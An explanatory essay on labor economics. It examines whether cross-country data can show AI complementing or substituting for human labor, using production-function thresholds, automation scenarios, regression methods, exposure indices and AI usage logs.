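# Can Cross-Country Correlations Show Whether AI Complements or Substitutes for Human Labor?

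## What it means for AI to complement or substitute for labor

Economists call a technology a complement to human labor when more of it makes an hour of work worth more, and a substitute when more of it makes that hour worth less. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) contrast the self-checkout machine, which replaces the cashier, with the autopilot, which makes the pilot more valuable. Artificial intelligence might resemble either one, and which it resembles affects pay, employment, and how a country divides its income between workers and the owners of machines and software.

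One country's history cannot settle whether AI complements or substitutes for human labor. US wages have moved since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but so have interest rates and trade policy, and nobody can rerun those years without AI. Comparing many countries offers more evidence because they differ in how much of their work AI could affect. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculated the AI exposure of 141 countries, meaning how much of the work done there AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. They scored each occupation and weighted the scores by the number of people in each. Luxembourg, with its large finance sector, scored 0.37, and Burundi, where about 3% of workers hold white-collar jobs, scored 0.14. If AI raises demand for human work, pay or employment should rise more in places with more AI, other things being equal.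 Most of the difficulty is in accounting for other differences between countries, but "complement" has to be defined first because economists use it in more than one sense.

### Two tests that can disagree

By the wage test, AI complements labor if more AI raises the wage that a given amount of labor earns, and substitutes for labor if more AI lowers that wage. The amount of labor is held fixed because wages could otherwise rise just because fewer people were working. By the labor-share test, AI complements labor if more AI raises the share of national income that goes to workers, and substitutes for labor if more AI lowers that share.

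The hourly wage equals the labor share times output per hour. Suppose an hour of work yields $100 of output and workers receive 60% of it, so the wage is $60. If AI raises output to $110 an hour while the labor share falls to 57%, the wage rises to $62.70. AI then counts as a complement to labor by the wage measure but not by the labor share.

Something like this may already have happened with older kinds of automation. The US labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. Their estimate needs some caution because it depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes with the unit. Measuring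 capital in thousands of euros instead of euros makes the logarithm negative, which can reverse the sign of the result. They also assume competitive markets, and acknowledge that if firms had gained market power and kept more of the proceeds, a lower labor share would mean lower wages.

The gap between the wage test and the labor-share test grows with the size of the change. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that full automation of production would make output grow explosively and the labor share fall sharply. Wages, the product of the two, could rise or fall. For the same reason, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, track wages and the labor share separately in their scenarios to 2030.

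### One formula with two thresholds

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from its inputs. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses one that separates AI from other capital:

Y = K^α [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ)

Y is output, K is physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines, and H is hours of human work. The variable a is the stock of AI capital, and φ is the productivity of each unit. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to physical capital, which Wabenga Yango sets at 0.33. The term in square brackets combines human work and AI, and ρ determines how easily one can replace the other.

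Economists usually express that ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to a change in their relative price. If σ is 2 and AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 2% more AI per hour of work. Inputs are gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. The model of developing economies in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) has the same two-layer structure, with an inner layer where σ governs substitution between AI and labor and an outer layer where physical capital's share of income stays constant.

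The two thresholds follow in a few steps. The bundle earns the fraction 1 − α of all income, and within the bundle AI earns the fraction

s = (φa)^ρ / [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]

while labor earns 1 − s. The labor share is therefore (1 − α)(1 − s). Now add 1% more AI and leave K and H alone.

- Output rises by (1 − α)s percent, whatever the value of σ.
- The labor share changes by −ρs percent. When ρ is positive, extra AI enlarges AI's part of the bundle at labor's expense.
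- The wage, being the labor share times output per hour, changes by the sum of the two: (1 − α − ρ)s percent.

The labor share falls when ρ is above zero, which means σ is above 1. The wage falls only when ρ is above 1 − α, which means σ is above 1/α, or 3.03 when α is 0.33. Wabenga Yango calls the output term the productivity effect and the labor-share term the displacement effect. Between the two thresholds, the labor share falls but the wage still rises, because the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect.

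The example below considers a 10% increase in AI in an economy where AI earns a 0.206 share of the bundle's income. Its figures are first-order approximations, equal to ten times the effects of a 1% increase.

| σ | Output | Wage | Labor share | Verdict by wage | Verdict by labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +3.4% | +2.1% | complement | complement |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.35% | −1.0% | complement | substitute |
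| 5 | +1.4% | −0.27% | −1.6% | substitute | substitute |

Output grows equally in all three rows, so we cannot infer σ from a productivity boom. The middle row is easy to misread. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), for instance, treats σ = 1 as the only threshold between AI that complements human labor and AI that replaces it. In Wabenga Yango's economy, that rule correctly predicts the direction in which the labor share changes, but gets the direction of the wage change wrong whenever σ is between 1 and 3.03. Published estimates of σ, which mostly concern ordinary capital rather than AI, are well below 3.

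The wage threshold also changes if the outer layer's elasticity is not one. It then equals that elasticity divided by physical capital's share of income, α. With α at 0.33, the threshold is 2.42 when the outer elasticity is 0.8 and 3.64 when it is 1.2. Physical capital's share also differs between countries. With an outer elasticity of one and σ at 2.7 everywhere, more AI would raise wages where α is 0.33 (threshold 3.03) and lower them where α is 0.40 (threshold 2.5). The same technology could therefore have opposite wage effects in two countries, even if both effects were measured correctly.

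A more serious limitation is that the calculation keeps K fixed. AI makes buildings and machines more productive, so investors have reason to add more of them, and the extra capital raises wages. If they add capital until it earns the same return as before, the same formula gives a wage gain of s/σ percent for each 1% of extra AI, which is positive at every σ. At σ = 5 the wage rises by 0.4% instead of falling by 0.27%, although the labor share still drops by 1.6%. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general starting point. They find that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and they say the data support that condition.

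How reassuring this is depends on timing. In Wabenga Yango's simulation, physical capital shrinks at first because savers move money into AI. Trammell and Korinek add that the path of wages depends on how important natural resources are, and the supply of land can't grow the way the stock of machines can. It seems fair to treat the 1/α threshold as a warning about the years before other capital catches up, and the labor-share threshold as the more reliable of the two.

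### Task, occupation, firm and country

So far there has been one σ for a whole economy. The answer can change with the level at which someone asks the question.

Within a single task, AI and a worker are usually substitutes, since the firm gives the task to whichever is cheaper. Across tasks they tend to be complements. For example, a legal case needs both research and argument in court, so a machine that searches the case law makes a lawyer's work in court more valuable. An occupation combines such tasks, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe how AI can raise or lower its pay. The wage rises when AI takes over the parts that need little expertise, because fewer people can do the remaining work, and falls when AI takes over the expert parts, because more people can do the job.

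*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that a task's exposure to AI cannot by itself establish whether a firm will adopt AI or whether a worker will lose a job. It cites evidence that firms investing in AI can expand sales and employment, though this growth could come at the expense of rival firms. Labor savings in one firm are an equally weak guide to wages. Wabenga Yango proves that a firm with a fixed quantity to produce needs fewer hours of labor when it has more AI, at any σ. The national wage can still rise, because the quantity produced does not stay fixed.

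An economy's elasticity of substitution can differ from that of its firms. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), every firm combines manual labor with the labor of checking AI's output in fixed proportions, so its elasticity between the two is zero. But when checking becomes relatively cheaper, AI becomes worthwhile for more firms, and the economy's overall mix of the two kinds of labor shifts even though no firm has changed its proportions. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy made up of firms with fixed proportions can have an elasticity of 1.

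A national average wage can also hide differences among workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers but depends on the labor of others. As AI becomes more productive, the second group's pay rises relative to the first's. One could reasonably call AI a substitute for the first group and a complement to the second, but the country's average wage would not show either relationship. Inferring how individuals fare from group averages is called the ecological fallacy.

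### The statistics of a comparison

A comparison of countries starts with data on AI and on some outcome for workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) is a useful example because it uses most of the standard tools. It uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries to study whether AI use changes the tasks in people's jobs. The study does not test complementarity because it looks at tasks rather than wages, but a study of wages would use the same methods.

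Correlation measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together perfectly, at 0 there is no such pattern, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. Henseke ranked occupations by how many of their workers used AI, ranked them again by how many reported that technology had changed their tasks, and found a very strong correlation of 0.92 between the rankings. This correlation does not show how large the change in tasks is or what caused it.

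A regression slope measures the size of a relationship. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits the data points, and it gives the average difference in the outcome when AI use is one unit higher. Henseke's 344 data points were broad occupation groups within each country, restricted to workers who use computers. The slope for new tasks was 0.647, so where AI use was 10 percentage points higher, the share of workers reporting that technology had created tasks for them was about 6.5 points higher. The slope for tasks that technology had removed was 0.186. Each slope has a standard error, which measures its uncertainty, and the true value plausibly lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

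A confounder is a third factor that affects both AI and the outcome, and so creates or hides a correlation between them. Digital technology in general is an obvious candidate. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across US sectors, the share of firms using AI has a correlation of 0.92 with the use of cloud computing and 0.90 with specialized software. If jobs change in sectors that use a lot of AI, the cause might be software that firms bought before ChatGPT existed. Across countries, the confounder is often income. Murugan and colleagues found that a country's AI exposure predicts its AI use well, but adds almost no predictive power after accounting for income and the share of white-collar workers. So if wages rose fastest in highly exposed countries, rich, office-based economies might be pulling ahead for reasons other than AI.

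Fixed effects control for some confounders without requiring data on them. A country fixed effect removes whatever is constant about a country, such as its legal system, by comparing the country only with itself at other times. A year fixed effect removes whatever affects all countries equally in the same year, such as a world recession. In an invented example, AI use in a richer country rises from 10% to 30% of workers over three years, and the hourly wage rises from $40 to $42. In a poorer country, AI use rises from 5% to 15% and the wage from $20 to $21.50. In the final year, each extra percentage point of AI use is associated with $1.37 more an hour, mostly because one country was richer to begin with. With country fixed effects, the slope drops to 11 cents. Adding year fixed effects lowers it to 5 cents, because the richer country gained 10 more points of AI use than the poorer one and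 50 cents more in hourly pay.

Henseke had one year of data and so used fixed effects for occupation and country. Adding occupation effects reduced the slope for removed tasks from 0.186 to 0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. The slope for new tasks fell from 0.647 to 0.401 with occupation effects, and to 0.205 when country effects were also added. Most of the pattern came from the kinds of jobs and countries in which people use AI. Fixed effects cannot remove a confounder that changes over time in only some countries, or one that affects particular occupations in particular countries.

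An instrument is a variable that changes AI use and affects the outcome in no other way, so the analyst can use only the part of AI use that it explains. Henseke multiplied each occupation's exposure score by average AI use in the rest of the country, reasoning that exposed occupations would adopt AI fastest where everyone else was adopting it. With this instrument, the slope for new tasks was 0.100 with a standard error of 0.164, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a moderately large one. The method depends on the assumption that exposure changes tasks only through AI, which no statistic can prove. Henseke tested this assumption indirectly by controlling for remote work, a sign of general digital change. The instrument's F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts AI use, fell from 43.2 to 18.7, so part of what looked like variation in AI use was evidently variation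 in digitalization.

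## What national statistics should show if AI changes from complement to substitute

A regression like Henseke's shows how AI use and an outcome moved together in one period. Economic theory gives reasons to expect that relationship to change sign later. Before looking at the data, an analyst should therefore write down what each national statistic would do under complementarity and under substitution, because otherwise almost any pattern can be taken as confirmation.

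The table below covers three cases. If AI is a complement, the wage rises and the labor share stays steady or rises. If AI is a partial substitute, σ lies between the two thresholds, and AI takes over some tasks while firms still need people for the others. If AI is a near-full substitute, firms need people for few tasks and the wage falls. Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and the real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation.

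| Statistic | Complement | Partial substitute | Near-full substitute | Does the sign differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | flat or up | up or down | down | only between the outer cases |
| Unemployment | flat or down | up for a while | up | partly; small rises are ambiguous |
| Average wage | up | up, but less than productivity | down | yes, in the last case |
| Labor share | flat or up | down | down, perhaps toward zero | yes, from the second case on |
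| Labor productivity | up | up | up | no |
| Capital share | flat or down | up | up | yes, as the mirror of the labor share |
| Real interest rate | up | up | up | no |

Rising productivity fits all three cases, and the real interest rate doesn't distinguish them either. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, prove that automation raises the return on capital as long as labor is scarcer than capital, whether wages are rising or falling, although new investment can later lower the return. Expectations alone can also raise interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect their wealth to determine how much AI labor they will control, and finds substantially higher interest rates before the technology exists.

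Employment is an ambiguous signal because it depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, an essay on the Substack newsletter aleximas, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten in total, the firm keeps one worker. If customers buy far more at the lower price, the firm hires. Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions within an occupation, as when software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and, Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, pay can rise while employment falls. In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, which is hard to tell from ordinary noise.

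The average wage in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total labor income shrinks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that this can happen near full automation, because fewer jobs need a person. Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, and automation leaves 40 of them with jobs that pay $60,000. The average wage rises by 20%, but total pay drops from $5 million to $2.4 million. An analyst should therefore record total labor income per person of working age next to the average wage, or the last column of the table may look like the first.

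### Why the wage can rise first and fall later

Korinek and Suh break all work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a level of difficulty that rises over time. If that level passes the hardest task people do, the economy has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest.

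Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines do, K the stock of machines (all capital, not only AI) and L the number of workers. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and while labor is still the scarcer input, output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where A is the general level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. Automating a further task then has two effects:

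1. Machines take over a task that people used to do. As long as there is more capital per automated task than labor per human task, output rises, and the extra output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. This is the productivity effect.
2. The displaced workers crowd into the tasks that are left, where each additional hour adds less. This is the displacement effect. It is weak at first and becomes very strong. Going from 10% to 11% automated puts about 1% more labor into each remaining task, whereas going from 89% to 90% puts in 10% more.

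Wages rise at first because the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect, then fall once the displacement effect becomes larger. Eventually each human task has as much labor as each automated task has capital. Labor is then no longer scarce, people start working alongside machines on tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

The figures below hold capital at ten units per worker and set A to 1.

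| Share of tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.23 | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 3.64 | 3.31 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 7.19 | 4.66 | 65% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10.99 | 1.21 | 11% | 0.98 |

The wage peaks when machines do just under 70% of tasks. The labor share falls from the start, slowly at first, and has dropped from almost 100% to 65% by the time the wage peaks. As machines' share of tasks rises from 70% to 90%, the wage falls by about three quarters even though output grows by half. The fall is more abrupt in Korinek and Suh's own example, which has the same amount of capital but stronger complementarity (an elasticity of 0.2). There, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, with the drop starting when machines do around 83%.

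The elasticity is 0.5 in every row of the table, so the σ test would classify AI as a complement throughout. This is consistent with the falling wage. While labor is still scarce, adding machines that do the same tasks raises the wage. The wage falls because machines become able to do more tasks. A country's AI use could rise for either reason, so a regression that measures AI with a single number mixes the two effects.

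### The race between automation and investment

The table holds capital fixed. Once investment responds, whether the wage ever turns down depends on which moves faster, automation or the capital stock.

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing 60.8% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker, chosen to match a labor share of 66%. With capital fixed at that level, the formula gives the highest wage when machines do about 58% of tasks. Their starting economy is already slightly past that point, and its wages keep growing only because investment adds enough capital.

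Korinek and Suh then calculate how fast automation can go before investment falls behind. With their parameter values, wages and output grow together in the long run if firms automate less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labor share falls toward zero. (In their proposition, the labor share goes to one in this range, which looks like a slip, since their production function implies zero.) Above 18%, wages collapse and then stagnate. These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, because they rest on a long-run growth rate of 18% a year, but their ordering shows that wages can rise forever while the labor share falls toward zero.

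In the model's "business as usual" scenario, firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages both grow at about 2%. Two AGI scenarios assume full automation in 20 years and in five. Wages rise slightly in the 20-year case, then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case they collapse after about three years. The wage falls from 1.40 at the start to 0.50 after the collapse, a drop of 64%. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse there too, but they recover from about the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again, so the sign of the relationship between AI and wages could change twice.

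In this model, AI changes from complement to substitute under the assumption either that automation outpaces capital accumulation or that human tasks have a maximum difficulty and machines reach it.

### Other routes to the same turn

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead assumes that every kind of work, including physical and social work, eventually becomes feasible with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The paper separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (such as energy and logistics), from supplementary work, which need not expand (such as live performance or hospitality). In this model, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. A worker is then worth only the computing power needed to replace them, and since total computing power keeps growing, the labor share tends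 to zero.

Restrepo's figures suggest that this limit is far away. All the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations per second. The paper's lowest estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵, which puts eight billion people at 8 × 10²⁴. Even if all bottleneck work were already automated, computing capacity would need to grow about 8,000-fold to match that total, and much more if the brain's true capacity is above the lowest estimate.

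In Restrepo's model, total wages are never lower than before AGI. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, which is 1 in the example above, and workers lose the gain that partial automation had brought them. Restrepo's proof imagines moving some workers into a zone without AI, where they produce as they did before. Today's workers would need to take their buildings and machines with them, and Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, although AGI might also expand the supply of those. The result therefore gives little assurance that wages won't fall below their present level.

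How a shift from complement to substitute would look in the data depends on whether computing power or know-how is scarce. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only once that becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly even as the labor share shrinks. If know-how is scarce, machines take over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it, and wages jump up or down. When AI learns the last task that a group of workers could do, their pay must drop, because it had included a premium for being the only ones able to do it. Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is a case of scarce know-how.

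In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model the gains from automating part of a job. They assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole, and that a worker freed from some tasks spends the time on the others. Suppose a worker spends an hour on each of ten tasks and achieves a quality of 1 on each, for an output of 1. If a machine does five of them equally well, the worker can spend two hours on each of the rest and double their quality, which raises output to 2⁵, or 32. Real gains would be far smaller because quality does not keep rising in proportion to time, but the increase in output explains why partial automation can raise labor income.

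In this example, with machine quality fixed at 1, output is highest when the machine does six of the ten tasks and the worker does the other four. The machine changes from complement to substitute when it becomes good enough to compete with a person who concentrates on very few tasks. The aleximas essay adds that a firm gains most from automating the last task in a job, because only then does it save the salary. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that workers in such jobs would become steadily more valuable until, quite suddenly, they were not needed.

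### What an estimate made before the peak can show

Suppose several countries have ten units of capital per worker and differ only in the share of work done by machines, which ranges from 10% to 50%. Along a straight line between the two ends of that range, wages rise by 0.052 units per percentage point. This estimate is right, and controlling for confounders would not change it because the example has none. Extending the line to 90% gives a predicted wage of 5.38, but the actual wage is 1.21. A larger sample from the same range would not fix the error, because it would still include no country past the point where wages peak.

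Countries also reach the peak at different times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage peaks at an automated share of 1 − 1/√(K/L + 1), which is 70% with ten units of capital per worker and 55% with four. If both kinds of country go from 60% to 70%, the wage rises by 12% in the capital-rich one and falls by 22% in the capital-poor one. A regression that pooled them would estimate an average of the two effects, which is accurate for neither. The specification should therefore let the effect of AI vary with capital per worker, not only control for capital per worker.

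### The case that labor stays scarce

Many economists expect the turn to come late or never, because an economy depends on its slowest parts. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such "weak links". The historical record fits this view. Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that in key US sectors the productivity of capital at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labor, which makes people the slow input, and slow inputs earn high returns.

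This explains why wages have done well so far. It is weaker as a forecast, because the tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are also weak links. In the table above, labor receives 91% of income after machines have taken over half of all tasks, but the wage later falls.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) contains a stronger argument. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with physical skills that people find easy. Suppose output combines cognitive and physical work, physical work earns a fixed share β of income, and even one essential physical task is impossible to automate. Then all labor ends up in physical work and the labor share settles at β, however much computing power there is. If β is 0.3 and cognitive work grows 1,000-fold, output and the wage both grow about 126-fold. If cognitive and physical work were gross complements instead, the labor share would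 climb toward 100%.

This depends on some essential task being impossible to automate. Restrepo would reply that a human-only bottleneck becomes more expensive as the rest of the economy grows, until it is worth spending even an enormous amount of computing power on it. High wages in the last human tasks are the incentive to automate them. That seems right for any task that is merely costly to automate, so the dispute is over whether there is some essential task that a machine can't do at any price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes one candidate, checking what AI produces. In that paper's model, AI work that expands without matching human oversight yields output that only looks valuable, so people are still needed to set goals, verify results and take on liability. But this raises the same question of whether AI could do the verifying too.

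The other defense of labor is that new tasks appear. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, find that automation lowers employment and the labor share when capital is fixed, and may lower wages, but that new tasks in which people have the advantage have the opposite effects. Consistent with this, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old elementary skills. Writing prompts for AI, for instance, involves defining a goal, reading a result and judging whether to try again. On that view, a new profession employs people only if AI cannot already do its parts, and the 60% figure comes from decades when machines could do few of those parts.

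Scarcity can also shift from labor to something else. When Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labor stops being scarce after 25, although there are always tasks that machines cannot do. A society can also decide to keep some work human. Korinek and Suh call such jobs, including those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Two countries with identical technology could then end up with opposite signs because one reserved more work for people.

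## Measuring how much AI each country uses

Testing any of this requires a measure of AI in each country. Korinek and Suh's model distinguishes the quantity of AI from the range of work it can do, and ideally a regression would include the two separately. No official series measures either one worldwide, so researchers make do with exposure indices, AI companies' usage logs, surveys of firms and workers, or data on patents and investment. The choice of measure can change the answer.

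### Exposure indices

An exposure index, such as Murugan and colleagues' figures for Luxembourg and Burundi, is an average of occupation scores weighted by employment:

E = Σ (share of workers in an occupation × the occupation's score)

Many studies give an occupation the same score in every country, so countries' scores can differ only because of their mix of jobs. The two countries and the scores below are invented.

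| Occupation group | Score | Workers in country A | Workers in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 0.50 | 40% | 10% |
| Clerks | 0.60 | 10% | 5% |
| Service, craft and machine workers | 0.20 | 40% | 35% |
| Farm and other manual workers | 0.10 | 10% | 50% |
| Exposure index | | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Managers, professionals and clerks contribute 0.26 to the index in country A (0.40 × 0.50 plus 0.10 × 0.60) and 0.08 in country B. This difference of 0.18 is larger than the gap between the countries' total scores because the other two groups contribute slightly more in B. Country A would score 0.35 even if nobody there had ever used a chatbot.

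A regression of wage growth on this index mostly compares countries that have many office jobs with countries that have few. An analyst can check this by replacing the index with the share of workers in office jobs. If the results barely change, the scores add little. The index also changes very little from year to year, so country fixed effects remove almost all of its variation. An analyst can still test whether wage growth in highly exposed countries departed from its earlier trend after 2022, but the estimate will also include the effects of anything else that happened to office-based economies in those years.

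An occupation that AI affects heavily may gain or lose from it, and economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried early on to build this into the score. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) used data on individual workers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia, India and South Africa, and adjusted exposure for how far AI was likely to support an occupation's workers instead of displacing them. Before the adjustment, the two rich countries were more exposed because they employ more professionals and managers. The adjustment reduced the differences between countries. The same happens in the invented example. Cutting the score of managers and professionals from 0.50 to 0.30, on the grounds that AI mostly helps them, lowers country A's index to 0.27 and country B's to 0.18, and the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09.

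The adjustment is reasonable for estimating who might lose a job, but it is a poor starting point for testing whether AI complements labor, because the analyst has already decided which occupations AI complements. "Complementarity" here also means a lower risk of displacement, which is different from a higher wage.

### Scores that differ by country

The other weakness of the standard index is that it assumes a task is equally open to AI in Luxembourg and Burundi. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) drops this assumption and uses a language model to assess 18,797 work tasks under the conditions of each of 124 economies. The tasks come from O*NET, a US database of the work done in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if current technology could take over a meaningful part of it in that country at acceptable quality and cost. The share of exposed tasks ranges from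 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

Local conditions affect judgments of AI exposure most in poor countries. In low-income economies, 43.2% of the judgments would change from "not exposed" to "exposed" if the model applied US conditions, compared with 6.7% in high-income economies. An index that uses the same scores for every country therefore overstates what AI could do in the poorest ones, perhaps by a lot.

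The Atlas percentages are shares of a US list of tasks, not weighted by how many people perform each one, so China's 61.6% is not the exposed share of Chinese working time. They also cover all automation, including robots and conventional software, so a study of AI should use only the tasks that Garg and colleagues mark as ones for which AI is central. Those tasks make up about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest.

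Each exposed task also has a label for whether technology would mainly replace workers, mainly support them, or could do either depending on how firms organize the work. In every country, more tasks are labeled "replace" than "support", and roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks could go either way. These labels don't show that AI is a substitute by the wage test, because each label describes a single task and the wage also depends on demand for all the other tasks.

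Garg and colleagues tested their language model's Atlas scores by checking whether they predicted the technology that firms use, each time leaving out the country they were predicting. The country-specific scores predicted better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, and adding them improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 European countries. The scores therefore contain information about adoption. But the model knew which country it was judging, and the strongest predictors of the exposed share were income per person and internet use, so the scores partly reflect how rich a country is. This can distort comparisons between countries. For example, countries with more informal work have a larger share of replacing labels among their exposed tasks, but the relationship reverses once Garg and colleagues control for income.

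### Usage logs

Usage logs are a closer measure of actual use, but they cover only one company's product. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, sorts samples of about a million conversations by task and, since August 2025, by country. For the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, it divided each country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7.00, the United States 3.62 and India 0.27.

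The score is a ratio of shares, so no country's score would change if every country doubled its use. Scores are also noisier for countries with fewer conversations. A country with 200 conversations, the minimum for inclusion in Anthropic's comparisons, has a margin of error of about 14% either way from sampling alone. China, the country with the highest exposure in the Atlas, has no score because Anthropic does not operate there.

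Scores from different editions are also hard to compare. Australia scored 4.10 in September 2025 and by mid-2026 led the world with more than six, as Tarre reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic (2026) replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began counting work done in Cowork, a newer product. These changes may explain some of Australia's rise, and year fixed effects would remove their effect only if it was the same in all countries.

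### What "automating" and "augmenting" use can show

Anthropic's logs also distinguish two ways of working with Claude, which makes them tempting evidence on complements and substitutes. Automating use means that someone hands over a task and Claude completes it, with little back-and-forth or with corrections along the way. Augmenting use means that the person learns something, works through a task together with Claude, or asks for feedback on their own work. Countries ask for different things, so the September 2025 comparison adjusts for the mix of tasks:

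1. For each country, Anthropic multiplied each task's share of conversations by the worldwide automation rate for that task. The sum is the automation share to expect from the country's mix of tasks.
2. It used this expected share to predict both the country's actual automation share and its usage score, and kept the parts that the prediction missed.
3. It fitted a line through those leftover parts. The slope was −3.1, and the line accounted for 39% of the variation.

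With the mix of tasks held constant, a country that scores one point higher on usage has an automation share about 3.1 percentage points lower. The 3.35-point usage gap between the United States and India corresponds to a difference of about 10 percentage points in automation share. Anthropic's web summary gives the result as roughly 3% less automation for every 1% more use, but the chart measures usage in points. For the United States, 1% more use is 0.036 points, which corresponds to an automation share about 0.1 percentage points lower.

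The correlation suggests that people in high-use countries tend to work with Claude, while people in low-use countries tend to delegate to it. It does not show that AI complements labor in high-use countries and replaces it in low-use ones. If a firm stops hiring a translator and an employee now polishes a translation with Claude over ten messages, Anthropic would classify the conversation as augmenting, although the translator has lost the work. A clerk who hands all the bookkeeping to Claude and moves on to better-paid work would count as automating.

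A country will not necessarily augment more as its use grows. Anthropic speculates that early adopters may delegate more, in which case the pattern across countries reflects the stage of adoption. Earlier data from the same source give little support to any stable rule. In the next edition of its report, Anthropic found that the share of conversations in which users delegate a task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39% between January and August 2025, then fell to 32% by November. Part of that swing may come from a change in the model that sorts the conversations. Anthropic also found no significant relationship between use and automation across US states in that edition.

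The country comparison also leaves out use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software. About 77% of that use was automation in August 2025, compared with roughly half of ordinary conversations. If AI is replacing paid work anywhere, it is likely doing so in these businesses, and the published country scores would not show it.

### Putting a dollar value on usage

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in the IMF paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, use the same logs to estimate the dollar value of the time AI saves. For each task, they multiply the number of conversations by the hours saved per conversation and the hourly wage in the relevant occupation. For example, they estimate that 34.2 million conversations a week across all AI products involve modifying existing software. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and a US wage of $50.89 an hour, that comes to $293 billion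 a year. The total for all tasks in 86 countries, using each country's own wages, is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of their combined GDP.

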